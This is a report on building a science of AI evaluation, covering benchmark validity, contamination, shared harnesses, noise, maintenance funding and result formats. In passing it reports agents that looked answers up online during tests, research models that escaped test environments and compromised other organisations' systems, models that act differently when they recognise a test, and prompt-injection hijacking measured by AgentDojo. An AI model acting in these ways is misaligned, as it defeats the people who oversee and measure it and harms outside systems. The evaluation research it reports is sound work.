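# Institutions and infrastructure for the scientific evaluation of AI systems

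## What is an AI evaluation, and what would make evaluation a mature science?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, together with the claim that someone draws from the result. A model might have to solve competition mathematics problems, handle an airline's customer requests in a simulation, or refuse to give a user instructions for something dangerous. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. An evaluation is first-party when the system's developer runs it and third-party when an outside body does.

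Researchers first used benchmarks to steer their own work. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that benchmark results now appear in release decisions, marketing material, procurement guidelines and policy debates. AI companies have also tied some of their safety commitments to test results, so it matters how those results are produced.

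### One score from start to finish

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, then a standard test of programming ability, rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains these scores in unusual detail.

The process starts with a question, in this case whether a model can do software engineering without supervision. Nobody can measure that directly, so the benchmark's builders chose a stand-in, the repair of existing open-source programs. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took resolved issues (reports of a fault or a missing feature) from 12 public collections of Python code and paired each with the change that human programmers had made. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. Builders control this step, and one of them,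 OpenAI, makes models that the benchmark would rank.

The next component is the harness, the software that gives tasks to a model, collects its answers and scores them. For SWE-bench, it supplies the issue text and the code from before the repair, and it hides the tests. Whoever runs the evaluation controls the harness, and mundane but serious mistakes happen there. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built a shared harness for agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps. They found that the program connecting a model to its tools can fail silently and lower the score. They also found that some providers had replaced a model without notice while keeping its name.

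Elicitation is the effort put into prompts, tools and computing time to bring out what a model can do. Developers largely control it for their own models, and they keep changing it. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a 2026 post by the person who wrote OpenAI's analysis, traces the changes release by release. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, with three tools. For Claude 4 it ran all 500, removed a planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, and for later models it went back to five. OpenAI used 477 tasks. Readers still compare the resulting scores directly. Even trivial choices can matter. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, cites a 2023 experiment in which prompt formatting alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

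Under SWE-bench's scoring rule, a model passes a task only if every test passes, both the tests for the repair and the tests that check that nothing else broke. But programmers wrote those tests to check one particular repair. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

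That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score roughly 84%, and the best models were already close to that. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The likely reason is contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the test material. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task never specified, and which came from a later version of the software. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all three could reproduce original repairs or task details. A held-out test, whose items stay secret, guards against this, but SWE-bench Verified was public. Its scores were lowered by bad tests and raised by contamination, and the two effects can't be separated using the score alone.

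The score also has sampling error. If the 500 tasks were a random draw from a larger pool, a score near 80% would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. Testing two models on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty about the gap between them, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better.

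The last step is the published claim, where the developer usually chooses what to report. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI deserves credit for this correction, but it was also competing on the benchmark, it chose when to make the correction, and no other company had to follow.

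### Who takes part

OpenAI helped build that benchmark, entered models, published scores and audited the result. Developers often hold several of these roles at once because they have the models, the computing power and the most pressing need for results.

Outside evaluators exist partly to break up this concentration. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, left OpenAI in 2022 in part because she wanted a neutral body to develop such tests, TIME reported in 2024. But outside evaluators are in a weak position. Safety testing still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

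Academics have produced many of the best-known benchmarks, often without learning how they were used. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who were unsure whether anyone used their work. Those in industry relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) at their own companies, rather than on published benchmarks. Five people recruited partly through the researchers' own networks cannot represent the field.

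Governments test AI systems through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and they also write rules that refer to tests. Funders decide which tests exist, and funding can also bring access to the test material. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians did not know this, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), and the disclosure came on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Buyers, regulators, journalists and the developers' own safety teams use the results, and most of them see a number and compare it with the previous one.

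### What "mature" means in practice

*We need a Science of Evals*, a 2024 post by Apollo Research, gave the question its current form. It uses aviation to illustrate three stages in a field's development. In a nascent field, like aviation in its first years, people are still working out basic terms and procedures. In a maturing field, like aviation between about 1920 and 1950, the parties agree informally on good practice. A mature field has formal standards and statistical confidence estimates, and everyone knows in advance what follows from a given result, so a law can refer to that result. Apollo placed tests for dangerous capabilities near the start of these stages.

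This post and later academic work imply that a mature science of AI evaluation would have valid measures, repeatable results, stated uncertainty, correction of errors, and institutions that outlast a single project.

Validity is the hardest to define. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or property it is said to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that social scientists have worked on this problem for more than fifty years with concepts such as ideology and democracy. They adapt a four-level framework. A background concept is the loose set of meanings people attach to a word. A systematised concept is an explicit definition that ties the word to observable things. Measurement instruments are the procedures that turn observations into values, and measurements are those values.

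To measure text that demeans social groups, an evaluator would first define the concept by choosing the groups, listing linguistic patterns that count as demeaning (such as equating a group with an animal), and deciding to add up their occurrences. The evaluator would build the measurement instrument only after that, by writing guidelines and training annotators, and then apply it to a sample of a model's outputs. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. For example, several benchmarks are presented as measures of mathematical reasoning, but the builders of one had problem-solving in mind and the builders of another had contributions to research.

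The framework helps locate the source of an error. The `get_annotation` fault in SWE-bench was in the instrument, and better tests would fix it. But better tests can't settle whether repairing Python libraries is what a buyer means by "software engineering", because that is a dispute about the concept. Wallach and colleagues also respond to the objection that current evaluations more or less work and everyone uses them. They argue that "more or less" is no longer enough once systems are widely used. That seems right for deployment decisions, but it is less clear for research, where a crude ranking can still point people in a useful direction.

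Evaluation results need to be reproducible, meaning that someone else can run the same evaluation from what was published and get the same result. Weidinger and colleagues add that findings should hold outside the conditions of the test, which is harder for generative AI because developers design these systems for open-ended use. They report that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for how people interact with the system.

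Apollo Research wants evaluators eventually to be able to support statements such as "the bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use". Readers of the post objected to the aviation analogy. An aircraft engineer has to guarantee a minimum, such as the distance a plane can fly. Someone testing for dangerous abilities often wants to establish a maximum, that no user could get the model to do a certain thing, and any new prompting technique can overturn that conclusion. Another reader thought that policy could manage with much less science, since one convincing demonstration of a dangerous act would be enough. Both points hold. Reassuring results need far more science behind them than alarming ones do, and a decision to release a model relies on reassuring results.

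Correcting an evaluation can mean revising the concept it measures as well as fixing bugs. In Weidinger and colleagues' example, conflicting thermometer readings led to better instruments, which changed what scientists understood temperature to be. This process takes longer than a benchmark usually stays in use, which is one reason they emphasize lasting institutions. Their three lessons from other fields are that metrics must track real-world performance, that evaluators must keep refining them, and that someone must establish institutions and norms.

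### Four diagnoses of what is missing

Hardly anyone in this literature thinks that AI evaluation is already mature. The disagreement is over what holds it back.

Kapoor and colleagues put tooling first, meaning the software, data formats and computing systems used to run evaluations. They call their harness "the missing infrastructure". Before it, setting up one agent benchmark could take a person a week, and running it could take weeks more. Of the nine benchmarks they studied, only two already had results for four or more of their chosen models using the same supporting software. With the harness, they completed 21,730 runs for about $40,000, under two dollars a run, and cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. In the saved logs, they found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. The practical argument for putting tooling first is that requiring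 evaluators to check each other's results achieves little if each check takes a month.

Li and colleagues stress that AI evaluation lacks norms, meaning shared expectations about how to design, run and report evaluations. Benchmarks have no convention like the version numbers and obsolescence warnings in software libraries, so people keep citing them long after they have stopped being informative. The history of SWE-bench scores also supports this diagnosis. Averaging 25 trials instead of five makes a score steadier but does not, on average, make it higher, so that change is hard to explain as an attempt to look better. The post on the evaluations ecosystem suggests that some trials fail in the rush before a launch, and the company reports the ones it has. An agreed minimum number of trials would fix this. Wallach and colleagues' diagnosis is also partly about norms, since on their account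 good methods exist but the field has not adopted them.

People may also evaluate AI systems badly because they benefit from it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares AI testing with university entrance exams and argues for testing that does not depend on goodwill. Developers can tune a model on test questions, submit as often as they like and publish only the flattering results, often without breaking any current norm, while people who build careful datasets get little recognition.

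*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents an economic model of the incentives argument. It defines a score as *s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*, where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is a systematic bias such as contamination, *ε* is random noise and *B* is the benchmark's validity, so noise grows as validity falls. Society should invest in validity until the last dollar spent brings a dollar of public benefit. A private producer captures only a fraction *α* of that benefit and so stops earlier. This result follows almost directly from assuming that *α* is below one, so the model clarifies the argument more than it proves it. The assumption is plausible, because anyone can read a leaderboard for free.

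The fourth diagnosis concerns institutions, meaning lasting bodies and rules that give someone the duty, money and authority to evaluate AI systems or to check those who do. Brundage et al. (2026) observe that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also says that technical talent is not what is missing. The best evidence comes from Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026). When it appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Outsiders could not discover, reproduce or verify this for themselves. A better harness or a reporting checklist would not have changed that, because no outsider had a right to investigate.

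A further view, which applies to all four, is that the measurement methods do not exist yet. UK AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and Barnes warned in 2024 that governments were planning around tests that nobody had invented. Models that recognise a test and behave differently during it make the problem worse. By contrast, when an OpenAI model produced machine-checkable proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026, anyone could download and verify them in minutes, as Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* points out. When results are this easy to check, it hardly matters who checks them or who pays.

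These explanations can all be partly true, and people who hold one borrow freely from the others. But they lead to different expectations, most clearly where one ingredient has changed and the others have not.

| If the main lack is... | we should observe... | and it would count against this if... |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Scores from different teams converge, and errors surface sooner, once the teams share software | Good free tools are in wide use and published results still cannot be compared |
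| Norms | Voluntary reporting standards change what evaluators publish | Evaluators endorse the standards but follow them only where it costs nothing |
| Incentives | Errors and omissions favour whoever reports the score; practice improves when buyers, journals or funders reward it | Evaluators with nothing to gain make the same mistakes, in both directions |
| Institutions | Good practice lasts where a body has duty, money and access, and lapses elsewhere when a grant or a company's goodwill runs out | Well-funded official bodies with access do no better than informal projects |
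| Methods | Independent, well-equipped evaluators still disagree or cannot state their confidence, except where a machine can check the answer | Careful use of existing methods yields results that predict behaviour after release |

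## What do shared tools for running evaluations do, and what problems remain?

Free harnesses for AI evaluation have existed for years, so there is already some evidence on whether shared software makes results comparable. The best known are Inspect (from UK AISI), lm-evaluation-harness (from the non-profit research group EleutherAI) and HELM (from Stanford University). All three do the same basic job, which is easiest to see in a small Inspect task.

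### One task in Inspect

The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* starts with a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a person understands that someone else can hold a false belief. The evaluator first supplies a dataset, here a table with an "input" column and a "target" column. In one input, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the question is where Hannah will look for it. The target is "pantry". (Hannah moved the sweater herself, so this is an easy item.)

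A solver then turns each input into an answer. The example chains three solvers: one adds an instruction to reason step by step, the next sends the prompt to the model, and the last has the model criticise its own answer. Because the final answer may be a whole paragraph, the scorer uses a language model to judge whether it agrees with the target, instead of looking for an exact match. Inspect logs the inputs, outputs and scores, and the evaluator can read what the model wrote for each question in a browser. All this takes about 20 lines of code, and testing another company's model means changing one setting.

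This task needs no sandbox, because the model only writes text. In a second example from the UK AI Security Institute, the model has to find a "flag", a piece of text hidden on a computer. The solver is an agent that repeatedly reasons, runs a command and looks at the result. Letting a model run any command directly on one's own machine is risky, so this task needs a sandbox. One extra line of code puts the work inside a Docker container, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. The scorer only checks whether the answer includes the flag.

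Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can replace one and keep the rest, but doing so can change the score. Someone who drops the self-criticism step from the Sally-Anne task still has the same questions and scorer, and may well report the result under the same name.

### Who maintains the tools now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, which Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, founded. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect.

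The older lm-evaluation-harness covers more than 60 academic benchmarks and is especially useful to people who train models. It can load a model's weights directly, test partly trained versions, and read the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) lists NVIDIA and Cohere among the organisations that use it internally. *lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) credits contributors including people at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Mistral AI, and several known only by a username. The harness's most visible user was the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, evaluated over 11,000 models. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard.

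Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models built *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* to report properties such as efficiency and bias alongside accuracy. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept the code available since 1 June 2026 but add no new features or leaderboard results. According to the policy, tests may stop working as companies change their interfaces and retire old models.

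### The MMLU case of 2023

The classic argument for shared harnesses comes from a 2023 discrepancy in scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* tested the same models with three programs that were all supposed to run MMLU.

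| Model | MMLU's original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The prompts differed only slightly. For example, EleutherAI's version left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The more important difference was how each program determined the model's answer. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model would have written some other word. HELM used the text the model produced, so any word other than the correct letter counted as wrong. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

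Switching between these rules raises some models' scores and lowers others'. Guessing gives 25% on this test, so GPT-NeoX was close to chance when it had to pick a letter and clearly above chance when the program compared full answers. The same change lowered LLaMA's score by 15 points. The ranking also changed. Falcon is ahead of LLaMA in the last column and behind it in the other two.

EleutherAI's contributors fixed this problem by rewriting their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face reran its leaderboard. But the fix only helped people who used the tool. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) noted that Google's paper on its Gemini models reported a score of 71.8%, while outside researchers had found 65.22%. Developers were not using open harnesses, and they published too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate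 them, even with a shared harness.

### Agents bring the problem back

For simple question sets, these differences matter less than they did. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that one open OpenAI model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and sampling settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. That range is within what chance could produce on such a small test. The differences matter more for agents, whose scores also depend on a scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15%.

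Even with the scaffold fixed, the computer an agent runs on can change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Epoch AI describes each task as a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script. Anthropic's engineers kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit on these resources than under the strictest limit.

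The experiment's six resource settings help to explain the rise. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely moved because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, agents began to solve tasks that they couldn't solve before. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing several large software packages, and under a tight memory limit they crash before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. The memory limit therefore affects which approaches succeed, but a single score doesn't show this effect.

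Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match. Anthropic competes on these leaderboards, but the finding applies to its own narrow leads as much as to anyone else's. The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

An agent evaluation needs much more equipment than a question-and-answer test. It needs an isolated computer for each attempt, working tools, and limits on time and on tokens, the small units of text by which companies charge for their models. These limits control spending, but a slow, careful agent fails if it reaches one before finishing. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to reset the limits in version 4.0, and every task now allows eight hours. In the leaderboard run for that version, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude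 Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

Running each task more than once adds to the cost. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They found that a score based on one run per task, which is what most papers report, could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the price of a test

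Kapoor and colleagues designed their shared harness, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), to handle this equipment in a standard way. An agent's developer supplies one short Python function. The harness then runs the agent on hundreds of rented virtual machines at once and records every call to the model along with its cost. The study tested nine models on web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service, and compared different scaffolds on some of the benchmarks. The runs produced 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or roughly 115,000 per run.

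A run costs under two dollars on average, but costs vary widely. One evaluation on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while one on Online Mind2Web, where agents use live websites, cost over $450. The researchers did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. On the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with another cost $171, while their accuracy differed by two percentage points. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy omits this difference in cost, which is probably what a buyer would most like to know. In Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, which compared three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks, the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points.

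Giving models more computing for reasoning did not reliably help either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, HAL's higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. Single runs vary enough that some of those 21 may be chance, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more computing always draws out more ability. In other areas it clearly can. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests may understate what models can do in cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An evaluator may therefore get a reassuring result only because its budget was small.

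Long transcripts are hard to review. With 2.5 billion tokens of logs, too many for people to read, Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the logs from several benchmarks and checked a sample of the results by hand. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks they examined, the agent had encountered an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. In one benchmark, the instructions were to return a blank answer when unsure, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as uncertain. Models lost points because of this conflict.

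The most serious fault was in the example agent that came with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Its prompt contained items from the test. The researchers found this only after paying for the runs, which they had to discard. The fault was in the benchmark's official code, so anyone else who used that agent would have had the same problem.

### Keeping a library of tests working

Inspect Evals is a library of ready-made tests for the Inspect harness. UK AISI started the library in 2024 with the British organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute, because many organisations were each writing their own private version of the same benchmark and nobody was reviewing the code.

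*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the first eight months of maintaining a repository that held more than 70 evaluations by the end of that period. Volunteers did much of the work, in five-week groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager. Each volunteer wrote a plan, had the manager and another volunteer review it, and then translated a published benchmark into Inspect's format. The maintainers read logs to check that a strong model or a person could complete the tasks. They also ran current models on part of the test and investigated if the score differed from the published one by more than 5%. Differences this large were fairly common, usually because the benchmark's creators had not published their exact settings.

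The check is imprecise because contributors often saved money by testing a random subset, spending at most $100 or using 10–20% of the data. If a model's true score is 70% and a contributor tests it on 100 questions, the result will be more than five points off by chance nearly a quarter of the time, even if the new code is perfect. The check could just as easily miss a fault that changes the score by a few points.

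Abbas and colleagues have a better method for deciding how many times to repeat each question. They run a pilot of 100 questions, ten times each, to calculate E[σᵢ²], the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, and Var(x̄), the variance between the questions' average scores. With *K* repeats, the noise from the model's own randomness shrinks to E[σᵢ²]/*K*. Once this is much smaller than Var(x̄), more repeats waste money, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. If the two variances were 0.10 and 0.15, for example, five repeats would cut the first to 0.02. The pilot's 1,000 runs are cheap for multiple-choice questions, but would cost about $1,800 for an agent at HAL's average price.

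Tests also need repairs after release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The original scores were therefore adequate for ranking agents, but would have misled anyone using them to judge how much an agent can do.

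Repairs to a benchmark make old and new scores hard to compare. Terminal-Bench now has a sensible rule for this, based on its version numbers. A change in the first part of the number means everyone must run the test again, a change in the second means they need only regrade the old answers, and a change in the third means the old results still stand. Li and colleagues had complained that benchmarks lacked such a convention. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because their solutions had become public.

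Inspect Evals has had trouble paying for its maintenance. In late 2025 its maintainers asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. They had asked UK AISI to fund three full-time posts and received enough for 1.2. They expected to have at most two-thirds of the engineering time they needed to answer bug reports and review new code promptly. Staff at UK AISI and its US counterpart had reported tests that crashed, failed without warning, or behaved differently after an update to other software. Some users repeated the quality checks themselves because they didn't trust the library's versions. Donors supplied the $50,000, and one of them remarked that a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or even millions.

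By May 2026 the library had more than 120 evaluations, and the maintainers decided that they could not keep them all compatible and well checked in one package. They stopped accepting code for new tests on 8 May, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Authors now keep their tests in their own collections and submit a short file to a central register. Each entry points to one frozen version of the code, so an update to one test can't break another. But review is weaker, because most quality checks now only inform users and no longer keep a test out of the register.

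Contributions to the older code are now restricted too. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November, a London non-profit called Generality Labs now maintains the library and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can report faults and send logs that demonstrate them. The framework the library runs on is also still changing. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) came out on 20 May, and the library released six months later requires at least version 0.3.285, about 60 version numbers higher.

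### The Engineering Playbook

Inspect is only one part of what a serious evaluator needs, and every new team used to build the rest from scratch. On 18 June 2026, UK AISI published the Engineering Playbook, a guide to its own set-up with links to the code it could release. The guide has five layers. "Evaluate" covers the testing framework. "Isolate" covers sandboxes and how to match their strength to the danger of the work. "Connect" is a layer between researchers and the companies whose models they call, which lets the organisation audit the calls and control its spending. "Run" covers the researcher's own machine, data and computing power, and "Scale" explains how to host the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

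The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that other organisations could use the layers as a plan for "building their own AISI". This could save a university group or a small government team months of design work, but they would still have to find engineers and pay for computers. Inspect Evals had difficulty finding engineers even though UK AISI funded and used it.

### Running the code and checking the claim

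Shared tools have largely standardised how people write down a task, connect it to a model and record what happened. This makes it much easier to rerun a test, but it helps less with checking whether an earlier published result was right.

Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, took a frozen copy of Inspect Evals and tried to reconstruct a past claim for each of 124 evaluations from the accompanying evidence, succeeding for 14. Among the other 110, the most common obstacles were that nothing tied the evidence to the claim (47 cases) and that the results needed for a comparison were missing (35). Even if the tests work, rerunning them can't confirm what an earlier evaluator saw, because a new run produces new evidence, often about a model that has since changed.

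People can disagree about an evaluation's results even when the records are complete. AgentDojo measures how often an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Qin and Tong calculated its results in several ways from the same recorded attacks. By the published method, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so Gemini looked safer. A more disputed method, which takes into account whether the agent was also doing its useful work, reversed the order, with 32.0% for Gemini and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.5 looked safest by both methods. A harness can calculate either figure, and a reader who sees only the final number can't tell which method was used. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format for evaluation results, is an attempt to keep such details attached to the score.

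## How can results from different evaluators be compared?

A published result usually consists of a model's name, a benchmark's name and a score. People often compare these results in tables, although each part can mean different things in different places. "GPT-4" may refer to one dated version of the model or to whichever version the company was offering at the time. Even a precise benchmark name doesn't guarantee agreement. Three organisations list scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, that range from 84.7% to 98.9%.

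The name of the metric can be ambiguous too. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better, and researchers use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. It equals e^(*L*/*N*), where *L* is the total prediction loss on the text and *N* is the text's length. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words. For Meta's Llama-2-7B, *Every Eval Ever* shows that the same total loss gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Someone who compared a compressed model's per-token figure with the original's per-word figure could conclude that compression had improved the model.

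### A record in Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever is a file format for evaluation results and a public database of results in that format. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group that Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host, launched it in February 2026. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reproduce a real record, whose main fields are these:

| Field | Value |
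|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Writer, Inc. |
| Relationship to the developer | third party |
| Harness | wasp, version 0.3.0 |
| Model | moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking |
| Dataset | GPQA Diamond, with the address of the copy used |
| Metric | accuracy, from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Date of the test | 18 April 2026 |
| Score | 0.8434 |

Suppose that Moonshot AI, which makes the model, submitted its own score of 0.90, and that its record also differed in the harness and the relationship to the developer. A table of bare triples would show only that the model has two scores, but the database keeps both records, so a reader can see that the higher score came from the developer, using different software. These differences narrow down where to look for the cause of the discrepancy, though they don't settle which score is better.

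A difference in the metric field would matter more. HELM's results for the MMLU-Pro benchmark use a metric named "COT correct", which applies to answers the model gives after writing out its reasoning. Software that sorts the records should not merge this metric with plain accuracy.

The format also has fields for settings such as the maximum length of an answer and temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. An optional companion file holds the prompt, output and score for each question. Contributors may leave most fields blank, because the designers wanted old, badly documented results to be eligible, even though this would leave many gaps in the database.

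The project has converters for logs from Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness, because few people would retype old results by hand. lm-evaluation-harness stores a score under a label such as `exact_match,none` and its standard error under `exact_match_stderr,none`. The converter creates one result from the score, attaches the standard error as its uncertainty, and translates the harness's record of whether a higher score is better. HELM spreads the same information over up to five files, which its converter combines. Volunteers have written further converters for public leaderboards, including those of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

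When someone submits a file, a program checks that the required fields are there and hold permitted values, and it warns of likely duplicates. A maintainer then reviews the submission. Neither reruns the test, so a wrong score in the right format can get in. Accepted records are permanent. A correction is a new record that points to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a label. If a developer disputes a result that someone copied from a leaderboard, the project's rules require maintainers to mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit another result, without deciding who is right.

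By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. About 71% came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. The model count is somewhat inflated, since the list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" and includes "Human". The project estimates that repeating all these tests would cost between $4,000 and $370,000. It considers the low figure unrealistic because it assumes a very cheap model throughout. Even the high figure assumes short questions and leaves out the extra cost of agents.

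### Finding out why two scores differ

The companion files can show much more than the totals. *Every Eval Ever* reran three older open models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with HELM's official ones, question by question. It matched the questions by a hash, a code computed from the text of the prompt and the reference answer, so that only identical questions would be paired. The matching worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

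The three failures all involved Entity-Matching, a test built on pairs of product listings. The official run and the rerun each had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but they shared no questions. HELM picks the questions by drawing a sample from a table with a fixed random seed. A newer version of pandas, a common Python library, had put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different products. Anyone who matched the questions by number would have compared answers to unrelated questions.

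Other gaps had different causes. One model's official score on a reasoning test was zero because it began every answer with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop, so every recorded answer was empty. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed. Chance alone can explain the remaining differences, because the test has models generate words partly at random. If a model succeeds on a question with probability *p*, two independent runs agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is below one unless success or failure is certain.

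### Evaluation Cards

Even when records share a format, readers have to work out which ones measure the same thing. Evaluation Cards, which the coalition published in June 2026, sorts the records and attaches warnings to them. It combines the database with catalogues of models and benchmark cards, which are benchmark descriptions that a language model drafts from published material. Its designers chose what to include after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing 12 people who run or use evaluations.

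Each score gets an address with up to five levels. The first is the family, a group of related benchmarks, such as those derived from MMLU. The second is the composite, a named bundle of benchmarks reported together, though not every benchmark belongs to one. The other three are the individual benchmark, the split (a part of the benchmark, such as its algebra problems) and the metric. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH has the address MATH family, Artificial Analysis, MATH-500, advanced mathematics, accuracy. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests models and publishes rankings.

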